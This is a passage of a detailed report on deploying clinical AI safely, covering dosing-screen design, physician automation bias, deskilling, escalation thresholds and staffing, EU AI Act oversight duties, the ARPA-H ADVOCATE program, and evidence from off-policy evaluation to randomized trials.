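|---|---|---|
| Current doses beside suggested ones | First five seconds | Shows the size of the change and exposes a wrong starting dose |
| Direction, followed by a range | First five seconds | Matches how doctors decide and how finely the model can choose |
| A close alternative | First five seconds | Tells the doctor that her own plan may be as good |
| Age of the main inputs | First five seconds | Lets her catch an outdated value before acting on it |
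| Trends over the past day | On request | Useful for a doctor new to the patient, but familiar to one who has been there all day |
| Inputs that most affected the output | On request | Helps her investigate a surprising suggestion |
| Other options, with the number of past patients behind each | On request | Supports negotiation, but takes time to read |
| Model facts label and local test results | On request | Matters before first use and after an update, not at every dose |
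| Predicted survival for each dose | Left out | Sicker patients received higher doses, so the figures could mislead |
| A single confidence percentage | Left out | Hides which kinds of uncertainty it covers |
| How often colleagues accept the advice | Left out | Adds social pressure without information about this patient |
| The word "optimal" and a green background | Left out | Make the suggestion look as if someone has already checked it |

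### Finding the failures in user tests

Hospitals will have to do more usability testing themselves. National Law Review notes that HTI-5 lets developers attest that they follow safety-focused design, whereas they previously had to test usability and report the results.

Crowding is the easiest fault to detect on a screen. A tester can show a doctor the screen for five seconds, hide it, and ask for the current dose, the suggested change and any problems with the data. Some of the cases should contain a planted error, such as another patient's weight. The tester should also interrupt the doctor, because a screen that works in a quiet room may fail on a ward.

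Small tests can miss serious problems. If all *n* doctors in a test notice the planted error, the share of doctors who would miss it could still, with 95 percent confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For six doctors, the size of the SepsisLab evaluation, that is 39 percent. For 60 doctors, it is about 5 percent.

Alarm fatigue develops over weeks, so a half-hour session will not reveal it. The hospital can estimate the risk through shadow deployment, running the software on real cases without letting its outputs affect care. It should count the alerts each doctor would have received per shift, and how many of those would have come after treatment had started. Once the alerts are live, a rise in the share that doctors dismiss within a second or two is a warning sign.

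Testers can detect false precision by asking doctors what a number means. In the dosing study, one clinician who saw the ranked options thought a higher score meant that patients had done better, and concluded, "Well then I'm gonna have to go with that." The score was the model's estimate, not an observed result. Testers can ask doctors how much worse the second option would be for the patient and compare the answer with the model's scores. If doctors think the gap is large when the scores are almost equal, the display needs to change.

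The hospital can detect persuasive wording by adapting its randomized test of explanations to vary only the phrasing. For example, some doctors would see "The optimal dose is 0.15" and others "Consider 0.10 to 0.15." If doctors who see the first version accept more wrong recommendations, the wording is adding to over-reliance, even if those doctors say they prefer it.

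## Making human review and escalation work

Even a well-designed screen protects a patient only if the person reading it can recognize a bad recommendation and feels free to reject it. Autonomous software also needs people to take the cases it cannot handle. Sellers often describe both roles as "human in the loop," a phrase that doesn't specify whether the person has enough time to think.

### What a reviewer needs

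*Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an ethics paper from the University of Tübingen, argues that doctors' freedom to decide deserves protection only because it helps patients. A doctor therefore has no right to ignore AI that would serve her patient better, but she may have a duty to reject advice that does not suit the patient in front of her. The paper sets three conditions for being able to make that choice:

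- Information: she can judge whether the advice fits this patient, which also requires that somebody has properly evaluated the tool beforehand. She does not need to understand how the software arrived at every recommendation.
- Competence: she knows what the tool is for, what data it uses and how it may be affecting her own skills. She can weigh its advice against guidelines and the patient's wishes.
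- Voluntariness: she can depart from the advice when she has good reason to.

A hospital can easily undermine the third condition without meaning to. The paper warns that fear of legal consequences could turn recommendations into "quasi-commands," and that shortages of staff and time can prevent adequate review. Rejecting an algorithm's output is also more work than accepting it, because the person who rejects it often has to produce more and better evidence than went into it.

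A reviewer can meet all three conditions and still have no real chance of spotting the error. Suppose software renews a blood pressure tablet because the record contains another patient's normal kidney test. A doctor who reviews the renewal using the same record will probably approve it, however careful she is. She needs a second source of information, such as a phone call to the patient.

A hospital can look for signs that a reviewer lacks something she needs:

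| What the reviewer needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Time | She approves cases faster than anyone could read them |
| Information | She sees the recommendation but not the readings behind it |
| Competence | She has not treated such patients without the software for months |
| Freedom to disagree | Rejecting advice takes a written reason, and accepting it takes one click |
| A chance to spot the error | She sees only the record that the software used |

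### How physicians respond to flawed advice

Several recent experiments gave physicians deliberately wrong advice from a language model. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trust or Verify?* to measure automation bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians assessed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. Those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

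All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training did not make them immune. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. A real product that was wrong 30 percent of the time would probably lose its users' confidence, so these results do not predict error rates in practice,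 but they do make it hard to argue that a senior reviewer is a sufficient safeguard.

A physician who agrees with an AI's wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake independently, so such agreement is not always automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave a matching diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8 percent of the time if they could not.

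The difference was not statistically significant, and one author works for the company that makes the assistant. But the lower figure matters for any plan that relies on review, because a reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the software will miss many of its errors even if she never defers to it. Physicians still did better overall with the assistant, including the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent without it.

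Evidence from real clinics is scarcer but more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, which suggests that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. But the comparison pools all the notes, so it gives little information about what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

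The effort of correcting an error also affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. The participants were not reviewing treatment, but changing a dose should still take no more clicks than approving it, since this is easy to implement.

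A more ambitious remedy is to tell reviewers which cases to be suspicious of. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which was seriously wrong in three. Only one group saw warning cues, which consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 to 13.9.

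This is one of the few interventions shown to reduce the damage from wrong advice, though the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Another limitation is that the researchers planted the errors. Three unrelated models may easily detect a planted error but be much worse at detecting a mistake they would all make, and a green light on such a mistake could make the physician less careful than no light would.

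### Whether reviewers lose their skills

A doctor who always works with AI may get worse at working without it, which would weaken both her review and her ability to take over. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the video as a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. The centers then used it for some procedures and not for others.

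Budzyń and colleagues compared only the procedures done without AI. In the three months before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures. In the three months afterward, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The two periods differed in other ways, however. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening program, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In a comment republished by Science Media Centre España (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the result. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of procedures, no better than before the centers introduced it. Loss of skill could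 explain that, but so could hurried doctors or patients with fewer adenomas.

In a letter with the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a different interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practice that part less and attend to other things, such as inspecting more of the bowel lining. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is missing or misleading. In the same exchange of letters, the Polish team described its own work as hypothesis-generating.

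A later trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7 percent of procedures before the AI period and 30.0 percent after it. Among the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. The Polish estimate was a 31 percent fall for adenomas. *Reply to Henry and East*, on a long-term Japanese study, likewise reports no evidence of deskilling but adds that only larger and longer studies can settle the matter.

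Skill loss is therefore a plausible but unproven risk. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling practice with the AI off. Doctors could practice vasopressor dosing on simulated patients, so that no real patient misses out on good advice from the AI.

### Escalation step by step

Escalation lets a clinician concentrate on the cases where she is most needed. Software that renews blood pressure tablets could do it in five steps:

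1. Estimate the uncertainty of this decision. The software can use the model's own probability, run the case several times and see whether the answer changes, or compare several models, as in the traffic-light trial.
2. Check whether the patient is inside the operating domain. Fixed rules can cover age, pregnancy and other drugs. A statistical check can flag a patient who resembles few of those in the training data. This step has to be separate from the first, because a model can give a confident answer about a kind of patient it has never encountered. Missing information should count as a failed check, since a record that doesn't mention pregnancy is not evidence that the patient isn't pregnant.
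3. Compare the uncertainty with a threshold, and escalate if it is higher.
4. Send the case to a named clinician with its context. She needs to know why the software stopped, what it has already told the patient, which facts are missing and when the decision is due. If she doesn't accept the case in time, it should go to someone else automatically.
5. Keep the patient safe while waiting. For a long-standing tablet, this might mean a few days' supply at the old dose, if nothing in the record makes that dangerous. A patient who reports chest pain needs emergency care immediately, not a place in the queue.

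The threshold in step 3 can come from the earlier formula for when review is worth having. If *q* is the probability that the software is wrong about this particular patient, review reduces harm when

q > (f × K + D) / (c × H + f × K)

As before, c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, f is the share of correct decisions she wrongly overrides, H is the harm from an uncorrected error, K is the harm from a wrong override, and D is the harm from waiting. With the earlier example's values, the software should escalate any case with more than a 2 percent chance of error, or 0.2 percent if its errors are ten times as harmful. If waiting also causes each patient 0.1 units of harm, the second threshold rises from 0.2 to 2.2 percent. The threshold should therefore vary with the kind of decision, and changing a dose usually warrants a lower threshold than renewing it.

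The calculation works only if *q* is accurate. When the software assigns a 2 percent chance of error, it should be wrong in about 2 percent of those cases. A hospital can check this on old records if it can reliably tell which answers were wrong.

### Why a confident wrong answer gets through

Uncertainty scores mostly reflect how strongly the model's information points to one answer. If that information is misleading, the model can give a wrong answer with low uncertainty. The pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of death had plenty of data supporting that rule, so its uncertainty for a typical patient with asthma was probably low. Lowering the escalation threshold is a poor solution. To catch a wrong answer with an estimated error probability of 0.1 percent, the software would also have to escalate every correct answer with an equal or higher estimate, which could be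 nearly all of them.

In the 2026 trial of citations by Chanda and colleagues, groups of three physicians judged whether the sources supported a language model's answers to 192 questions. By majority vote, they found at least one supporting source for 154 answers, 11 of which were wrong. They found none for the other 38, 13 of which were wrong. A hospital that escalated only the unsupported answers would have sent 20 percent of the questions to a clinician and caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, but it would have missed the 11 that had a supporting source.

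A clinician might not have caught those 11 either, since physicians in the trial often gave up a correct answer when a wrong one seemed to have a supporting source. The same feature can get an error past both the threshold and the reviewer, so the two safeguards are less independent than they appear.

Fixed rules help because they apply however confident the model is. The renewal software could, for example, refuse to renew certain drugs without a kidney test from the past year. Hospitals can also review a random sample of the cases that the software did not escalate. In the earlier example, the 900 cases that the software kept contained five errors. If that happens every day and a clinician checks 45 of the 900 at random, she will come across an error about once every four days. By then the patient may already have the tablets, so the review mainly protects later patients, and only if she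 recognizes the error and someone fixes its cause.

### How many reviewers escalation takes

The hours of review needed each day are

hours = requests × share escalated × minutes per case / 60

For 1,000 requests a day, this gives:

| Share escalated | Cases a day | Hours at 4 minutes each | Hours at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 200 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 66.7 | 166.7 |

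If a clinician can do six hours of careful review in a shift and each case takes four minutes, the hospital needs about half of one clinician's time when 5 percent of cases are escalated and more than two clinicians when 20 percent are. The random sample of 45 cases adds another three hours. Escalated cases are the difficult ones, so ten minutes each may be more realistic than four.

If a hospital assigns one clinician to the 200 cases, she has 1.8 minutes for each. Each case needs four minutes of reading, so she will skip something. Whether time pressure itself increases automation bias is unclear, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes the earlier evidence as ambiguous.

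Daily totals also don't show how busy particular hours are. Suppose 60 of the 200 cases arrive between eight and ten in the morning. They need four hours of work, so two clinicians can just keep up. One clinician would finish 30 by ten o'clock and need until noon to clear the rest, even if no more cases came in. The waiting time adds to *D* in the formula and could cancel out the benefit of review for some patients.

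A fault can overwhelm the clinicians. If the laboratory's data feed breaks and 60 percent of requests fail the check for missing tests, the day's review grows to 40 hours. It is safer to decide beforehand how long the queue may get before the software stops accepting requests and patients go back to the ordinary route. Relaxing the check to shorten the queue would remove the safeguard when it is most needed. A hospital that reduces review in stages, as Utah's prescribing pilots do, also needs far more reviewers at the start.

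### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes several of these needs legal duties for high-risk systems. Under the current timetable, it will apply to high-risk medical devices from August 2028. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. Providers can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the hospital to take, or do both.

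As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

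Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each decision, so an autonomous system can comply. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The requirement for a safe state is particularly useful in medicine, because it forces the maker of a vasopressor pump to decide what happens after someone presses stop. The duty on automation bias is weaker. All the physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a course on AI, and those who got flawed advice still scored lower than the others. The article also sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of patients per reviewer, so a hospital could have trained staff, a stop button and a clear screen and still give one clinician 1.8 minutes for each case.

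### ADVOCATE and automated supervision

If there are too few clinicians to review an autonomous system's decisions, another AI system might do some of the checking. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding an attempt at this. On September 9, 2026, it named the teams for ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million program to build AI agents that care for people with heart failure between visits. These patients often need repeated changes to their drugs.

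According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, the agents should be able to change appointments, medications, diet and exercise plans autonomously. They should also escalate to the patient's human care team when necessary. Three companies are building them:

- Atman Health is combining a voice interface with a decision engine based on medical evidence. The agent chooses which diagnostic questions to ask each patient.
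- Tempus AI is extending its existing patient app with continuous monitoring and a closer analysis when a patient's health changes.
- Updoc is separating conversation from clinical authority. A language model talks to the patient, but a set of rules written by clinicians must approve every action before it happens.

Updoc's design protects most directly against a confident wrong answer, because its rules apply regardless of the language model's confidence. But the rules can still allow a bad action if the model misinterprets what the patient said.

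A separate supervisory system will monitor the agents after deployment. TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* reports that Stanford University is building this system with three stages. The first filters out unusual cases, the second applies rules, and the third is an auditing agent that investigates recommendations and explains its verdicts.

Duke University will provide a platform for testing the agents across five health systems and rural sites. Kaiser Permanente plans to deploy them across 21 medical centers and more than 260 clinics. It will use shadow deployment and randomized trials in ordinary care. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the program independently. The companies have 24 months, until around September 2028, to submit their applications to the FDA.

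ADVOCATE has not yet shown that the agents treat heart failure safely or that the supervisor catches their mistakes. The supervisor's value will depend on how often it catches the agents' confident errors. If both rely on similar language models, they may make the same mistakes, just as the Spanish physicians and their AI assistant sometimes reached the same wrong diagnosis independently. The trials should therefore report how many errors the supervisor misses. They should also report its false alarms, because each one that reaches a clinician adds to the hours in the staffing table.

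ARPA-H justifies the program partly by noting that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. Health systems in those counties will have to arrange for someone elsewhere to answer when an agent escalates a patient at night, and that person will need enough time and local knowledge to help.

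## Gathering evidence before a system treats patients

A hospital has to know how often software is wrong to decide how much review the software needs. Old records give only indirect evidence of this for treatment software, since they don't show how patients would have fared on doses they didn't receive.

### Estimating a new policy from old decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the results of a new treatment policy from decisions people made under an old one. The most common method, importance sampling, weights each past patient by the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient received, divided by the probability that doctors chose it.

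Suppose the records contain 100 patients whom the software places in the same state. Doctors gave 80 of them a higher dose of norepinephrine, and 48 survived. The other 20 got a lower dose, and 14 survived. A new policy would give everyone the lower dose. Patients who got the higher dose have a weight of zero, and those who got the lower dose have a weight of 1 / 0.2, or 5. The 14 who survived on the lower dose count as 70, so the method predicts 70 percent survival under the new policy, compared with the 62 percent who actually survived.

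Now suppose the doctors could see something that the record left out, namely which patients were sicker:

| | Survived on the higher dose | Survived on the lower dose |
|---|---|---|
| Milder cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Sicker cases | 30 of 60 (50%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| All | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

The higher dose was better for both groups. It looked worse overall because doctors gave it mostly to sicker patients. This is *confounding*, in which something that affects both the treatment and the outcome distorts the comparison between treatments. At the survival rates in the table, giving all 100 patients the lower dose would save 54 of them, eight fewer than the doctors saved.

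If the record included severity, separate weights for the two groups would give the right answer of 54 percent. But the five sicker patients who got the lower dose would each need a weight of 13 to represent all 65 sicker patients. One more survivor among those five would raise the estimate to 67 percent.

Treatment over several days makes this worse, because the weights multiply:

estimated value = (1/N) × Σ w × R, where w = Π [ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ]

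N is the number of patients, R is a patient's outcome, and the product runs over every decision in that patient's stay. π(a | s) is the probability that a policy chooses action *a* in state *s*. If the new policy always picks a single dose in each state, a patient's weight drops to zero if the doctor gives a different dose even once. If doctors gave the policy's dose half the time, only about one patient in 262,000 would match it through 18 rounds of dosing.

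Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found this problem in real sepsis records. They trained a dosing policy with 750 states and 25 actions, like the AI Clinician's, and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of those patients had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. One method ranked a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors above every other policy, because it counted only patients well enough to need neither.

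A simpler check of the software's recommendations was no more reliable. Researchers sometimes plot death rates against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the software recommends. Deaths are lowest where the two match, but Gottesman and colleagues got the same shape of curve for random doses and for no treatment.

They also found that the recommendations could depend on chance. When they repeated the clustering with different random starting points and 100 states, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26 percent of treatment choices. A developer should therefore report how often a retrained copy of the software would give the same patient the same dose.

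### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Three of the AI Clinician's developers helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which proposes three questions for readers of such studies: whether the software had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the evaluation really used, and whether the software will behave as intended on new patients. The paper concludes that old records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

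Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in the AI Clinician's published results, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They also argued that the scoring favors the software in the hardest cases. When a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it barely counts against software that would have chosen a different treatment.

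Critics also objected to the four-hour steps, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one step. The record may then seem to show a doctor giving the drug at normal pressure. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the system and found a patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while the software recommended no treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and that one patient proves little. They also noted that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours, which is very unusual. They said the method had evaluated the policy of giving no drugs only on the healthiest patients, and that the AI Clinician could not have the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

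The reply is convincing about the single patient but less so about the scoring. If a method can rank withholding all drugs above real care, a high score is weak evidence for any policy. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended dose. They offered this as reassurance, but in the other 237 states, at most 5 percent had. They agreed that the system needed prospective testing, on new patients, before clinical use.

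### Better studies of old records

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, avoided several of these problems by asking the narrower question of when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on norepinephrine. Their model used hourly steps, a yes-or-no decision and rewards for short-term improvement as well as survival. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 others. The model would have given vasopressin to 87 percent of the test patients, while doctors gave it to 31 percent. Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation had 19 percent lower odds of dying in the hospital.

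That is a large benefit for this drug. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, cite randomized trials in which vasopressin and similar drugs cut the risk of death by an estimated 5 percent (range: a 13 percent fall to a 4 percent rise). The records also lacked important facts, such as which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. According to Murray and colleagues, an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both treatment and death by about 46 percent each.

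Critics also question the model's rewards. It lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so many small gains could outweigh a death. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomized trial, VASSPR, that compares adding vasopressin when other vasopressors reach a dose equivalent to 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute with waiting until 0.4. The trial can address part of the uncertainty by testing whether starting earlier helps, but it does not test the model.

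Confounding can also enter through the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The reward depended on patients' disability three months later, which largely reflects how severe the stroke was. With this reward, one policy seemed clearly better than the doctors (p = 0.0002), and a standard check suggested that only a very strong unrecorded factor could explain the difference.

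Rhee then removed the part of the reward that a model could predict from the patient's condition at the start. The apparent gain fell by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. This correction can also remove some real benefit, but Rhee estimates that loss at no more than about 27 percent. A buyer should therefore ask how the developer accounted for the severity of patients' illness in the reward as well as in the choice of treatment.

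### Testing for dangerous doses

Even if nobody knows the best dose for a patient, experts can agree that some doses are dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards, then counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician chose them:

| Patient's situation | Hazardous choice | How often doctors made it |
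|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Mean pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Mean pressure of 55 or less, with signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal pressure, with signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made the hazardous choice less often than doctors in three of the situations. The difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice, a value they found by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices, the original AI Clinician made 20,079 and the retrained version made 18,929.

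The retrained version still selected a hazardous dose 88 percent as often as doctors did. A penalty makes the software less likely to select a dose, but a fixed rule outside the model can block it completely. Since all four hazards are defined by measurements in the record, an autonomous pump could block these doses and alert a clinician.

The rule would need exceptions because, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, some of the doctors' choices were probably deliberate, such as leaving low pressure untreated in a dying patient or keeping pressure high after certain brain hemorrhages. They also did not measure whether avoiding the hazards improved outcomes. They estimated off-policy values of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician and 0 for the doctors. On the AI Clinician's original scale, where survival earns 100 points, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, so the estimate is not believable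 as a forecast.

### Making a safety case

A *safety case* sets out a claim about a system's safety, an argument for the claim and the evidence behind each step of the argument. Festor and colleagues followed a method called AMLAS, which links each hazard to a requirement for the software and to tests of that requirement. For a vasopressor pump, one part of a safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** In this unit, the pump will not leave a patient's mean pressure below 55 for more than five minutes without a response.
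- **Argument:** This could happen if the sensor fails, the software chooses too low a dose or the drug stops flowing. An alarm covers the first and third possibilities, and a fixed rule covers the second. A nurse can correct any of them within five minutes.
- **Evidence:** Engineers disconnected the sensor and blocked the line in repeated tests. The rule caught every such dose in old records. Nurses responded in time in unannounced drills.

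Writing the argument down makes its gaps easier to find. If all the drills took place during the day, for example, there is no evidence that the claim holds at night. It also shows what changes with autonomy. The safety case for an assistive version could rely partly on doctors rejecting bad doses, as they did 83 percent of the time in the simulated ward. An autonomous version needs another way to catch those errors, because no doctor approves its doses.

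### From old records to a randomized trial

Each stage of testing answers questions that the previous stage could not:

| Stage | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on old records | Whether the software makes obvious errors, and in which patients | What would have happened on the doses it recommends |
| Shadow deployment | Whether it works with live data from today's patients | How patients and staff respond to its advice |
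| Supervised use | How clinicians use it, and whether they can stop its errors | How it would perform without them |
| Randomized trial | Whether patients do better with it than without it | Rare harms, later software versions and patients outside the trial |

Tests on old records should report results separately for different kinds of patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. The system's recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions but performed significantly worse in complex cases. An autonomous system with the same average could harm patients with complex cases, who most need good judgment.

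Independent tests matter too. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that, in an outside evaluation, Epic's widely used sepsis model detected only 33 percent of cases and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct.

The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) calls a "silent" trial, also known as shadow deployment, a key initial step before a model is used in patient care. It can reveal missing data, delays and patients unlike those in the training records, but not how patients would respond to the software's doses. If the software recommends less fluid at two o'clock and the doctor gives more, its recommendation at six is for a patient whose condition reflects the doctor's dose.

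Supervised use tests the software and the clinician together. Sivaraman and colleagues also asked 228 US critical care physicians to make six complex decisions with imperfect AI advice. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3 percent of the time, but always following the advice would have lowered that to 31.8 percent. This is reassuring about the assistive version, but it is also a reason not to use good results from supervised use to justify removing the supervisor.

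A study of real patients can still be confounded unless it assigns treatment at random. The same review describes TREWS, a sepsis alert studied in more than 590,000 patient encounters. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they responded more slowly. But patients were not randomly assigned to have the alert or go without it, and clinicians may respond faster on better-staffed wards or when a case is clearer, either of which could affect survival.

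A randomized trial solves this problem, but it would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 40 to 35 percent. Even a trial that large could miss a fatal error that occurs once in 10,000 doses.

The AI Clinician has moved slowly through these stages. Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to test it in shadow mode in two British hospital groups. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the developers presented batches of patient data to off-duty doctors. The next study, which the registry lists as not yet enrolling, would run the software at the bedside in four intensive care units, with an estimated 64 doctors and patients taking part. It is meant to prepare for a large randomized trial, so eight years after publication the AI Clinician still lacks evidence that it saves lives.

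### The FDA's competency test

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper outlines a somewhat different route for generative AI. Testing every possible input is impractical when users can type anything, so the agency is considering assessing the system's competency instead. FDA Law Blog explains that this approach is modeled on a doctor's career, with training, licensing, supervised practice and periodic reevaluation.

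The assessment would begin with *benchmarking*, which would use no patients and would test the device's clinical knowledge, safety behavior and ability to handle varied cases. *Clinical confirmation* would then check that the device works in realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options for confirmation, from tests on old patient data to shadow deployment, actors playing patients and a randomized trial. The developer would choose an approach that fits the device's risk and justify the choice.

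The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real cases and watch for declining performance. This monitoring would help when a device relies on another company's language model, since that company may change the model without involving the device maker.

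The exchange makes sense for software whose errors are visible and reversible. It is much riskier for treatment whose harm looks like the disease, because monitoring may not detect the harm. A licensing exam works for doctors partly because years of supervised practice accompany it, so a good benchmark score should not replace the clinical stage. FDA Law Blog notes that the FDA has suggested this kind of exchange before but has been reluctant to make it. The blog also objects that the paper doesn't explain how developers should set the requirements a device must meet.

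### Systems that already adjust treatment

Some machines already adjust treatment without a person approving each change, and randomized trials support several of them. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes and a pump adjusts the insulin. Brown and colleagues tested such a system in 168 people in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). With the automated system, the share of the day that participants' glucose was in the target range rose from 61 to 71 percent. It stayed at 59 percent among those who used a sensor and an ordinary pump. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

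Closed-loop control of norepinephrine is closer to the treatment of septic shock. In *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* (2021), Joosten and colleagues randomly assigned 30 patients having major abdominal surgery to automatic or manual control of the drug. Patients' blood pressure was more than 10 percent below their usual level for 1.6 percent of the operation with the automatic system and 15.4 percent with manual control. The automatic system held the target much better than staff did, but the trial was far too small to establish whether patients had fewer complications.

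Keeping a measurement on target doesn't always help the patient. Komorowski and colleagues point out that earlier randomized trials in sepsis found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets. In the ACTiVE trial, about 1,200 critically ill adults received either closed-loop ventilation, which adjusts itself to the patient's oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, or ventilation that staff adjusted according to a protocol. The closed-loop group did not have significantly more days alive and off the ventilator in the first 28 days. Automation might still save staff time, even if patients don't recover faster.

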